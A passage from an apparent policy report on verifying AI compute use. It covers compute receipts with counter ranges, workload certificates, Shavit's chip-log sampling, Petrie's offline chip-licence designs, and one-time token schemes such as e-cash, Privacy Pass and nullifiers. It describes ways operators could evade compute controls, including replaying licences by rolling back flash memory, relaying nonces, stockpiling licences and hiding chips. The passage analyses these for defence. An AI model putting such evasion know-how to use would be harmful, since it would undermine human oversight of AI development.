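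Suppose a chip performs three units of work for run A, two for a secret job and one for a declared job C, all in one session. The log for C will show six units, since any of the earlier work could have influenced C. Six is a safe upper limit on C's compute, but an inspector accounting for the chip's work would find all six units explained, including the two spent on the secret job.

Receipts that gave a range would close this gap. The check described here is an extrapolation from the flexHEG design and has no test behind it. Each receipt names a chip and the stretch of its counter that the work occupied, from a to b. The counter measures running time and never goes down. For any two receipts from the same chip, the inspector requires

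b₁ ≤ a₂ or b₂ ≤ a₁

so that one range ends before the other begins. A rising counter passes each value only once, so two separate pieces of work can't both include the same value. If two ranges do overlap, the inspector counts the shared part once. In the example of the secret job, the receipts would show 0 to 3 for A and 5 to 6 for C, and the stretch from 3 to 5 would have no explanation.

Serial numbers would be simpler, but they catch only exact copies. A guarantee processor can combine the same receipts in different ways for different purposes, and each combination would have its own number. Suppose one receipt covers hours 9,000 to 9,300 of a chip's life and another covers hours 9,200 to 9,500. Both would have valid serial numbers and appear to add up to 600 hours of work, but their ranges overlap by 100 hours, so the true total is 500.

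For each chip, the inspector then computes

unexplained time = (final reading − first reading) − distinct time in the receipts

The chip must sign each reading together with the inspector's nonce, and the counter must keep its value when the chip restarts. In the flexHEG procedure, each restart begins a new session at zero, so an operator could omit an entire session without leaving any sign of it in the other logs.

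If each of the 10,000 chips worked on 100 jobs in the month and each entry took 40 bytes, the records would total only 40 MB. Deciding where one job ends and the next begins would be harder than storing the records, especially on chips that switch between jobs many times a second. The check also doesn't show whether a job was harmless. An operator who gets a false description into a receipt can still pass the check by presenting that receipt once with a valid range.

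### What inspectors have to share

An inspector with all the receipts can run the check alone. If two sites have separate inspectors, somebody has to compare records, and the simplest way is to compare lists of chips. If each inspector has a list of the chips at her site, she can reject receipts signed by any other chip. The two inspectors then need to exchange only their lists, to check that no chip is on both. The lists would need dates for chips that moved during the month. If a log covers a run spread over both sites, each inspector would credit only the entries for chips on her own list.

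A list reveals how many chips an operator has and roughly where they are. Petrie and colleagues expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections anyway, which would require a registry of owners and locations. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

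States that refuse to exchange lists would have to compare the ranges themselves, which would reveal much more. A rival could work out how many chips each job used, when it started and how long it took, and use that to estimate the size of an unreleased model.

Disguised ranges would reduce the damage. Each guarantee processor could hold a secret key k and compute a tag for every hour h on its counter:

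tag = H(k ‖ h)

The same hour on the same chip would produce the same tag on every receipt, but nobody without k could tell which chip or hour it was. The inspector at each site would check the full receipts and pass on only the tags. In the example, the two inspectors would exchange 7.0 million tags, or about 224 MB at 32 bytes each, and find 1.0 million of them on both lists. They would learn the total number of chip-hours and the number of matches. (This too is an extrapolation, and it works only if each state trusts the inspector who checked the receipts. Jobs that shared an hour would also produce false matches, so the intervals might have to be shorter.)

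Baker and colleagues describe a computer cluster that both states help to secure, which could also be used here. Each state could load its full receipts, and the cluster would release only a short answer, such as whether any ranges overlapped. No special tags would be needed, but both states would have to agree that the cluster was safe, which may be harder than designing the tags.

Inspectors can work offline for a month and compare records afterwards, but they will then discover a duplicate only after the operator has used the hidden time. That delay is tolerable for accounting but not for permissions to run a chip, because somebody has to refuse a reused permission before the chip runs. The comparison also has to include every state where the operator has chips. With ten states, that would take 45 pairwise comparisons or one joint register.

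Small sites matter too. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state breaking an agreement would probably spread a run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Each of the two sites in the example is that size.

### Receipts that never reach the inspector

The overlap check can't detect work that the operator leaves out, because removing a receipt from a valid set doesn't make the remaining receipts overlap. Every defence against replay has this limit, because each one examines only the certificates it is given.

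Baker and colleagues take up this problem for workload certificates, which chips would sign to record how they produced a model, an output or a test result. They want these certificates to be complete as well as authentic. The operator should be unable to delete one quietly or avoid producing it. The scheme relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, and offers four ways to reveal missing certificates:

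- **A stored count.** The chip keeps a count of the certificates it has issued, in storage that only the approved software can change. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 409, three are missing. Here too, the chip signs the count together with the inspector's nonce.
- **Continuous memory.** The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which it loses if the power goes off. The inspector sends it a password at start-up and asks for it back later. If the chip still has the password, it has been running the whole time.
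- **Accounting.** Each certificate includes the chip-hours the work took, and the certificates must add up to the operator's known total.
- **Confirmation of receipt.** The chip regularly sends its certificates to the inspector and loses some of its functions if no confirmation comes back in time.

The first two reveal omissions on a chip that the inspector can query. Accounting works across thousands of chips, but only if the inspector knows how many there are. An operator with 12,000 chips can account for every hour of 10,000 of them and hide work on the other 2,000 in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden chips as a separate task, which includes tracking chips from the factory onwards.

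All four also depend on the approved software actually running. Baker and colleagues doubt that security features in the current or next generation of AI chips will be robust enough, because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' security features. An operator could also add an altered chip to a cluster of unaltered ones and use it without issuing certificates. The unaltered chips could guard against this by requiring proof that every chip they communicate with runs the same software.

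### Accounting with outside sensors

If inspectors don't trust the chips, they can estimate the total from outside. Baker and colleagues suggest using electricity meters to establish how many hours the chips were active, and then checking how much of that time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on a job, and it can be anywhere from under 1% to about 90%. If the inspector assumes 40% and the operator achieves 50%, work that took 4.8 million chip-hours will appear to account for 6.0 million. That error can hide 1.2 million chip-hours, as many as the duplicate receipt. Inspectors should therefore assume a high figure, but then an honest operator with less efficient software may be unable to account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues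 suggest giving such operators technical help.

Declared work no longer carries a range from a trusted counter, so an operator can run a job once and claim to have run it five times. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for identical or nearly identical submissions and insist that they be rare, reasoning that an efficient operator would store a result instead of computing it again. This rule is weaker than the one about ranges, because a laboratory may have good reasons to repeat an experiment and a cheat can vary the copies slightly. An operator can also pad its declaration with a program full of pointless operations that it never performs, which Baker and colleagues consider harder to detect.

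### Shavit's chip logs

An earlier proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), uses digests of model weights instead of adding up receipts. Each chip would pause at random moments, compute a digest of the weights in its memory, and either store the digest or sign it and send it to a central server. The operator would later have to match every digest with a record of a training run that could have produced those weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the logs and look for signs of tampering.

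An operator may use one training record to explain digests from thousands of chips, since they all worked on the same run. Presenting the record again gains nothing, because inspectors ask about each sampled chip separately, and a record of run A doesn't explain weights from run B. Sampling also catches hidden logs. If a fraction q of the chips contain evidence of undeclared training, or of tampering to remove it, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss it is roughly

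(1 − q)ˢ

The 1.2 million hidden chip-hours in the example equal 1,667 chips working all month. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips would record at least one, so q is about 0.16. Fourteen inspections would then have about a 91% chance of finding the hidden run. Spreading the work across more chips would make it easier to detect. If all 10,000 chips each spent 120 hours on it, about 39% of them would contain a snapshot of it, and five inspections would give about the same chance of finding it.

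A state could instead spread a run over many companies. Shavit would address this by treating all operators as one that holds the world's stock of chips. Finding a run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

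However, the proposal has a large gap. Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and accepted that some chips would have to stay outside the scheme until someone found such a way.

### How much of this exists

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that versions built into the chips would displace older hardware in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work. A version added to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the network card, could come sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one such version in under two years.

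That period has almost passed. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still described flexHEG as a proposal, mainly for new chips, and expected older chips to remain in use for years with limited or no guarantees. Ansari, also writing that month, lists "FLOP tracking with double-counting prevention" as something the architecture supports, but this is a description of the design rather than a test result.

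Software for individual runs is further along. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version of workload certificates from 2023, and Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on credible records of how a model was trained. Such records can describe one model well without showing what the operator's other chips were doing. Baker and colleagues say that using the data passing between chips to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

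Inspectors could start checking computing capacity right away. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with access to data centres could count chips and install cameras without any new hardware. In the example, that would confirm the capacity of 7.2 million chip-hours, but the inspectors would still depend on the operator's account of how it used them.

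## Chip licences: permissions that a machine uses up offline

A chip licence is a signed permission to run one chip for a limited amount of work, unlike a compute receipt, which covers work the chip has already done. The chip stops when the allowance runs out. The chip itself verifies the licence, whereas in server attestation it proves something to a verifier elsewhere. It must be able to check the licence offline, because it may be in a data centre with no outside connection, or belong to a smuggler who would never connect it.

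In what researchers call offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a recent licence. The regulator can't count on reaching a smuggled chip with an "off" command, so it stops the chip by issuing no more licences.

### The 2024 firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. A licence has three fields and the regulator's signature σ:

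- c, the identity number of one chip
- i, the number of the licence
- a, an allowance in clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock)

The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Clock cycles measure how long a chip runs but not what it does. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and the design only has to switch chips on or off.

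The chip stores m, the highest licence number it has used. When it starts up or reaches the end of its allowance, it looks for a licence that meets four conditions:

c = the chip's own number, i > m, a is a sensible amount, and Verify(regulator's public key, (c, i, a), σ) = valid

If the chip finds a licence, it sets m to i and then adds a to its meter. The meter falls as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence, and it computes nothing until it finds one.

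The condition on c prevents transfer to another chip, provided the owner can't change the chip's number. The condition on i prevents replay and needs very little storage, because the chip stores only one number rather than a list of used licences. However, the owner has to use licences in order. If the chip accepts licence 43 first, it will reject licence 42.

The chip must also record the licence before crediting the allowance. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power between the two steps and use the licence again. With Petrie's order, a power cut at that point wastes the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a workshop report that Petrie co-wrote, warns designers about power cuts timed in this way.

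### How old memory brings back a used licence

All this depends on the stored value of m. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, which outside equipment can usually rewrite, the owner can roll it back:

| What happens | Stored value of m | Licence 42 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner copies the memory | 41 | Unused |
| The chip runs on licence 42 | 42 | Used |
| The owner writes the old copy back | 41 | The chip will accept it again |

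By repeating this every week, the owner could run the chip indefinitely on one licence.

Signing the memory doesn't stop the owner from restoring an old copy. If the chip signs its record with a private key, the owner can't forge a record with a lower number, but the old copy already contains a genuine one. The chip signed "m = 41" when that was correct, and the signature is still valid after the owner restores the copy.

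A monotonic counter prevents the attack because the owner can't restore its earlier value. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny electrical links that a chip can blow but never repair. A chip that has used 41 licences has 41 blown fuses, and it blows another when it accepts licence 42. Restoring the flash memory has no effect on the fuses.

Many chips already have a counter of this kind to block old firmware. The licensing scheme needs that protection too, since an owner could otherwise reinstall a genuine earlier version that never checks licences. A chip that is never updated past a flawed release can keep running it with a valid manufacturer's signature, so Petrie wants thorough testing before each release.

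Fuses are scarce. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. For a chip with a working life of five years, or 1,825 days, each licence must last

1,825 ÷ number of spare fuses

days on average. With 50 fuses that is more than five weeks, and with 200 it is about nine days. A regulator would prefer short licences, because a chip can keep running until its current licence ends even after the regulator has decided to stop it.

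Restarts use up fuses as well, because the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever the power goes off. A chip with 50 spare fuses that restarted once a week would run out in less than a year. Saving the allowance in ordinary flash memory would make replay possible again, since an owner could restore an earlier copy with more allowance left. Petrie says that keeping the allowance would require rewritable memory protected from outside changes. O'Gara and colleagues outline how such a counter could survive a power cut. A capacitor could hold enough charge for the chip to save the latest reading, or the chip could round its recorded use up at each start, so that switching it off never gave the owner extra time.

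Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has the necessary protected memory, but the documentation doesn't show how much of it is free. As a fallback, a chip without this memory produces a request containing a nonce each time it starts, and runs only after the regulator has signed that request.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, turns the fallback into a hardware design. The firmware version has single points of failure, so one successful physical attack could unlock a chip. The new design would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block controls some essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps it switched on as follows:

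1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authority over a network or on a storage device.
3. The authority signs a licence for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the licence is for its current nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its function.

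An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Each block contains only a public key, so it holds no secret to steal. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The blocks don't need memory that survives a power cut. Each one starts with an allowance of zero and a new nonce, so an attacker gains nothing by restoring an old state unless a nonce repeats.

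### The chance of a repeated nonce

Petrie estimates this chance in a footnote, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. The number of earlier licences is then

n = 10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹²

or 3.65 trillion. The footnote prints 36 trillion, about ten times too many. With the right figure, the chance that one new nonce matches any earlier licence is

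n ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ (3.65 × 10¹²) ÷ (3.40 × 10³⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶

which is about 1 in 10^26, not the 1 in 10^25 given in the paper. The slip makes the design look slightly weaker than it is.

An owner could keep restarting chips in the hope that a new nonce would match one of those 3.65 trillion licences. If all billion blocks drew a new nonce every second for five years, the expected number of matches would be about two billionths. A match would unlock one block for one licence period.

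The calculation assumes that all 128 bits are unpredictable. If a fault left only 40 of them random, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible nonces, fewer than the licences already issued, and repeats would be common. Random number generators are hard to check, so Petrie suggests combining several random sources and adding some blocks that don't rely on randomness.

Those blocks build each nonce from a unique block number and a counter. Every time a block uses a licence, it records the use in one bit of antifuse memory by closing a link that the chip can never reopen. Daily licences for five years require 1,825 bits, and Petrie allows 2,000.

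| | Random nonce | Block number and counter |
|---|---|---|
| Why an old licence fails | Nonces almost never repeat | The counter never goes back |
| Permanent memory per block | None for past licences | About 2,000 bits |
| Main weakness | Poor randomness | A used licence that the block fails to record |
| Licences signed in advance | Impossible, because nobody knows the next nonce | Possible, because the authority can predict the next nonce |

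A chip with a thousand blocks would need 2 million bits of this memory, far more than the number of spare fuses on an existing chip. Five years of daily licences would use 1,825 bits in each block, leaving only 175 for extra licences after restarts, or 35 a year. At two licences a day, the rate in the collision estimate, each block would need at least 3,650 bits.

Another variant uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature method. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a licence consists of the 50 bits that the nonce selects. Old licences are of some use to an attacker here, because a hundred of them reveal up to half the secret, leaving about 25 bits to guess for a typical new nonce. Petrie estimates that guessing them would take roughly a year at one guess a second. An owner who could restart the block until it produced an easier nonce would need less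 time, so these blocks look more useful as a supplement than as the main defence.

### One verifier, so no shared registry

Single use of a signed permission is hard to enforce offline because a verifier can't check whether another verifier has already accepted it. Chip licences avoid this because only one device can accept each licence. Either the licence names a chip that records the licence's use in protected memory, or it answers a nonce that the chip generated. A million chips can therefore enforce single use without contacting each other or a shared registry.

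Even if each licence works only once, the authority may not know which chip it has licensed. In the main 2025 design, a block has no private key, so it can't sign its nonce. The laboratory could switch off a declared chip and send the authority nonces from an undeclared one, which is a form of relay. An authority that knew the laboratory had 10,000 chips could refuse to sign more licences than those chips need. That would limit how many chips ran at once, but not which ones. Identifying the chips would also require attestation from each one or inspections of the data centre.

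Each 2024 licence names a chip, but an owner can still request one for a chip that has been smuggled elsewhere. Petrie expects regulators to make surprise inspections and stop licensing any chips they can't find.

### Stockpiles, stolen keys and lost connections

An owner can save licences instead of using them. If the regulator has issued a year's worth in advance, it can't stop the chip until those run out. In the 2024 paper, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after the chip provides a signed statement that it has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a protected clock in the chip so that licences can expire on a fixed date. The clock would need protection against physical tampering, because an owner with access to the chip might try to slow it.

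Random nonces make stockpiling harder because the authority can't sign a licence until the block has produced the nonce, and a power cut erases any allowance. An owner could still build up an allowance by loading several licences in a row, so the authority has to limit how many it signs.

A thief who steals the authority's private key can defeat both designs by signing new licences for any chip or nonce, without reusing old ones. Petrie proposes that several independent bodies, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, sign each licence, and that different batches of chips use different keys. The 2024 design stores the public key in firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it after a theft. The 2025 design builds the key into the circuits, so nobody can set it wrongly, but chips already sold would keep accepting licences signed with the stolen key.

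Losing the key would be just as serious. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently once they used up their allowance. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

A broken connection to the authority has the same effect for as long as it lasts. Petrie would issue licences that last for days and plan for other routes, such as satellite links or someone carrying a storage device. If each chip has a thousand blocks, one round of nonces takes up 16 kilobytes per chip, or 160 megabytes for 10,000 chips, which fits on a memory stick. Operators of isolated data centres may object even to this, because any regular output could carry leaked data, and random numbers look the same as encrypted secrets.

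The authority's workload is larger. A million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day, would require about 23,000 signatures a second.

Petrie intends both designs to make physical tampering too expensive to repeat across thousands of chips, but doesn't present either as tamper-proof. The main adversary considered in the 2025 paper is a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars. The paper treats defending against an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal.

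### A permit for one training run

A chip licence gives permission to run a chip, but a regulator may want to approve one named training run. Suppose it approves 8 × 10^24 operations for run A on 10,000 offline chips. If it signs a single permit that names the run but no chip, every chip will accept the permit as unused. Each could then perform the full amount, for a total of 8 × 10^28 operations.

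The regulator would have to divide the permit before issuing it. Each chip's share is 8 × 10^20 operations, or about 23 days of work at 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Every share needs its own chip number and licence number, and the shares must add up to no more than the approved total.

This limits the amount of work, but the laboratory could use the shares for run B. Petrie mentions licences for particular weights or approved workloads only as future work. The following is an extrapolation from the two designs, with no test behind it. The permit would need:

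- a run number, with digests of the approved program and starting weights
- a trusted component on each chip that compares these digests with what the chip is actually running
- a meter that counts operations, since clock cycles don't show how much training a chip has done
- a way for each chip to refuse to work with chips that have no share in the same run

The weights also change at every step. After a restart, the chips would have to verify that a saved checkpoint belongs to run A, for example by checking a signed chain of training records. Otherwise the laboratory would have to go back to the starting weights or ask for a new permit.

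If a chip stops responding before it has used all its licences, the regulator has to decide whether to give its remaining allowance to a replacement. The chip may be broken, or the laboratory may have hidden it to use later. The regulator could issue licences one day at a time, which would limit any duplicated allowance to one day's work per chip, but the chips would then need daily deliveries. If the chip being replaced still works, it could sign a statement that it has cancelled its remaining licences before the regulator approves the transfer.

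Several governments might want to approve a training run together. Ansari classes this kind of shared control as speculative and finds no prototype. Nobody has settled how the governments would manage their keys, which would have to sign, or what should happen if one didn't reply.

### Outside assessments and Nvidia's objections

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware design would take three months and a more robust version six months. But Ansari's April 2026 review cites a judgement by Barnett and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms lack functional prototypes.

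Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to resist attacks that infer secrets or cause errors, and the estimate leaves few transistors for these. This seems to matter more for design effort than for chip area. Even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, a thousand blocks would use only 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

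Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand service, which O'Gara and colleagues point out requires customers to buy licences to unlock some processor functions. This shows that licensed hardware can work commercially, but Intel doesn't have to defend its licences against states that want to build forbidden models. A scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari compares with Intel's, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it.

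In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected built-in off-switches, arguing that they would create single points of failure, give hackers and hostile states a target, and damage trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in official access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The company accepts features such as remote wiping on phones because they are optional and the user controls them.

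Some of these objections don't apply to Petrie's designs, because the designs are public, the owner would know about the licences, and the chip doesn't obey remote shutdown commands. But the objection about single points of failure does apply to the authority's signing key. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but also gives an attacker, or a government in a dispute, more ways to hold up a licence.

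Ansari expects governments that import chips to resist a system that lets a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, switch off their computers. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

### The position in late 2026

US lawmakers have focused on finding chips rather than licensing them. In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a co-sponsor, covers only the tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that the act would reveal where chips are but would not disable diverted ones.

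Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected even to tracking, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not confirm this, and the remark concerned location, so it is not evidence that the company could or would build licensing into its chips.

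On 30 November Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Fleet Intelligence gives a remote verifier information about a chip, whereas a licensed chip would itself have to check whether it had permission to run.

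*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act was still pending at the start of December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Foster plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips and make each chip check its own licence.

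## Electronic cash and Privacy Pass: one-time tokens with many verifiers

A chip licence can work offline because only one chip will accept it. Other one-time tokens are harder to control because the holder can take them to any of several verifiers, each of which needs to know whether another has already accepted the token. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since 1982, when David Chaum proposed electronic coins. Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous tokens for websites, uses some of the same ideas, and the IETF published its specifications in 2024. Electronic cash and Privacy Pass are the best-studied examples of one-time tokens with many verifiers, because their designers had to assume that holders would copy tokens and that honest holders would want privacy.

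No used-token registry for AI training-run or release certificates was publicly known as of late 2026, although a private one could exist.

### Coins that the bank checks online

Chaum (1983), in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, wanted a payment system that took account of both personal privacy and criminal use. If a bank simply signed coins with serial numbers, it could note each number when a customer withdrew the coin and recognise it when a shop paid it in. With a blind signature, the bank signs a coin without seeing it. Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, describe how Alice withdraws a dollar and pays Bob's shop:

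1. Alice picks a random number x and computes its hash f(x). She also picks a random number r and sends the bank B = r³ · f(x) mod n, the remainder after dividing by a public number n.
2. The bank takes a dollar from her account and returns the cube root of B, modulo n. Only the bank can compute this, because only the bank knows the factors of n.
3. Alice divides the answer by r, which leaves C, the cube root of f(x).
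4. Alice gives Bob x and C.
5. Bob checks that C³ = f(x) mod n and immediately calls the bank, which accepts the coin only if x is not on its list of spent coins.

In a small example, n = 55, f(x) = 7 and r = 3 (a real n has hundreds of digits). Alice computes r³ × f(x) = 27 × 7 = 189 and sends the remainder after division by 55, which is 24. The bank returns 29, because 29³ also leaves 24. Alice divides 29 by r modulo 55 and gets 28, since 3 × 28 = 84, which leaves 29. Bob confirms that 28³ leaves 7. The bank saw 24 and 29 when Alice withdrew the coin and sees 7 and 28 when Bob deposits it, and without r it can't link the deposit to the withdrawal.

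A copied coin fails because it contains the same x. But Bob has to contact the bank during every sale, which Chaum and colleagues considered rather expensive.

### An offline coin that identifies the cheat

Their alternative, presented in 1988, lets Bob accept a coin without calling anyone. The coin hides Alice's identity in k pairs of numbers. For each pair, Alice picks a random number a and computes

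b = a ⊕ u

where u identifies her account. The symbol ⊕ compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Either half alone looks random, but together they give a ⊕ b = u. The coin itself contains only digests of the halves, so Alice can't change them later.

When Alice pays, the shop asks for one half of every pair, chosen at random, and checks the answers against the digests. Suppose k = 4 and u = 1011, and Alice spends copies of one coin at two shops:

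| Pair | a | b | Bob's shop receives | Carol's shop receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 1101 | a = 0110 | a = 0110 |
| 2 | 1100 | 0111 | b = 0111 | a = 1100 |
| 3 | 0001 | 1010 | b = 1010 | b = 1010 |
| 4 | 1111 | 0100 | a = 1111 | a = 1111 |

Both shops later send the coin and Alice's answers to the bank. For pair 2 the bank now has both halves, and 0111 ⊕ 1100 = 1011, which is Alice's account. The bank learns nothing if both shops happen to ask for the same half every time, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. Two spendings therefore reveal her identity with probability

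1 − 2⁻ᵏ

or about 94% for four pairs. With 20 pairs, the method fails about once in a million.

Carol has still handed over the goods. The scheme identifies a cheat afterwards but does not limit how many times a token can be reused before the shops report to the bank.

The bank must also check that the hidden identity is Alice's without looking inside the coin it signs. It asks her for 2k candidate pairs, picks half of them at random for her to open, and signs the rest. With k = 4, Alice could put a false identity in four of her eight candidates, but she would avoid detection only if the bank opened the four honest ones, a chance of 1 in 70.

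Chaum and colleagues showed that Alice could abuse the basic scheme by spending a coin at Bob's shop and telling a dishonest shopkeeper, Charlie, her answers. Both shops would then send the bank the same answers, and the bank would know that one shop was lying but not which. To prevent this, each shop gets its own fixed pattern of requests, and any two patterns differ in many places. A fixed pattern alone would let Alice reuse a coin at the same shop, so the shop also adds some random requests or keeps a list of the coins it has accepted. Thirty regulators could have different patterns with only five pairs, since 2⁵ = 32, though more pairs would give better protection against false ones.

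The bank could also abuse the scheme by framing Alice as a double spender. To protect herself, Alice puts extra random numbers into the identities in her candidates and signs digests of those numbers. The bank sees the numbers in k of the 2k candidates during its check. To prove that she cheated, it must produce the numbers from at least k + 1 candidates, which it can't do unless she has spent a coin twice.

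A regulator usually knows which laboratory it is dealing with, so it could detect double use by comparing serial numbers with other regulators. The hidden identity is useful when an honest laboratory wants to stay anonymous, for example to stop the token issuer from tracking where it uses its tokens.

### Tokens for websites

Websites often want to know that a visitor is a person or a paying subscriber without learning who it is. Privacy Pass originally helped them limit abusive traffic from anonymity services such as Tor. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (RFC 9576; Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes the overall design. *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (RFC 9577; Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024) specifies how websites request and accept tokens, and RFC 9578 covers how issuers make them.

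In Privacy Pass, a website sends the visitor a challenge that names an issuer the website trusts. The visitor passes a test, such as solving a puzzle or showing that they have a genuine device. The visitor's software then generates a random 32-byte nonce, and the issuer authenticates this nonce and a digest of the challenge without seeing either. The website checks the resulting token and should reject any nonce it has already accepted for that challenge.

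Two optional fields in the challenge determine how widely the website has to share its list of nonces. One names the websites that may accept the token. The other contains a context, such as a fresh random number or a value computed from the current hour. Pauly and colleagues say that if a token has no context, every server able to accept it must share the list until the issuer's key expires or changes. If the token has a context, only the servers that accept that context have to share the list.

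Suppose a website accepts a million tokens a day and its issuer changes keys every 30 days. Without a context, the website has to store up to 30 million nonces, or 960 MB. If it ties each token to the current hour, it can delete the list when the hour ends, and an average hour's nonces take up about 1.3 MB.

Naming one website also prevents other abuses. If several websites accept the same tokens, a dishonest one can pass another site's challenge to a visitor and use the visitor's answer on that site (a relay attack). It can also request so many tokens that the visitor has none left for the other sites. Pauly and colleagues therefore recommend limiting tokens to one website unless replay is acceptable, for instance because accepting a token has no lasting effect.

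Visitors also have their own reason not to reuse a token, because two websites that receive the same one can tell it came from the same visitor. This wouldn't deter a laboratory that gives every regulator its name anyway.

Since the issuer never sees the challenge, it can limit how many tokens someone gets but can't tell where they will use them. This could suit a laboratory that is entitled to one use and wants to keep the place secret. The issuer would give it one token, which the laboratory would secretly tie to a single regulator, and that regulator would need only its own list. (Privacy Pass was not designed for this, and the laboratory would have to choose the regulator before it obtained the token.)

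*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a draft extension, is less suitable for separate regulators. Only the issuer can verify its tokens, so the issuer must also run the website.

### Recognising a repeated proof without the holder's name

A laboratory that uses zero-knowledge proofs may hide the serial number as well as its name. The registry can then recognise a second use with a nullifier, a marker that always comes out the same for the same secret and context:

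N = H(s ‖ context)

Here, s is a secret number linked to the laboratory's credential. The laboratory reveals N and proves, without revealing s, that it computed N correctly from the s linked to a valid credential. The registry stores N and rejects any later proof with the same N.

The context determines which repeat uses the registry can detect. If all 30 regulators use the context "trial of model A", a second use anywhere produces the same N. If each regulator puts its own name in the context, the laboratory gets 30 unrelated markers and can use the credential once with each regulator. *zk-X509* (2026), a system for proving identity on blockchains, gives each registry a different marker so that nobody can follow a user from one to another. A proof made for one blockchain also fails on any other.

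The holder must not be able to vary the marker. *A Lightweight Ethereum Voting Prototype for Hospital Ethics Committees* (2026) computes it from the voter's account address, the case number and a random number chosen by the voter. A voter could choose a new random number to get a new marker and vote again, so the paper also directly records which accounts have voted on each case. The reported tests don't cover this stronger rule, and it can't stop one person from voting through two registered accounts.

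A registry for AI certificates could have the same weakness. If it computed markers from the digest of a model's weights, a laboratory could change one weight and get a new marker. Using the nonce in the root record of Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses chains would be no better, because the laboratory could start two recording sessions for one run. The marker should come from a number that the issuer assigns once and the laboratory can't change.

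### Registries for AI systems in 2026

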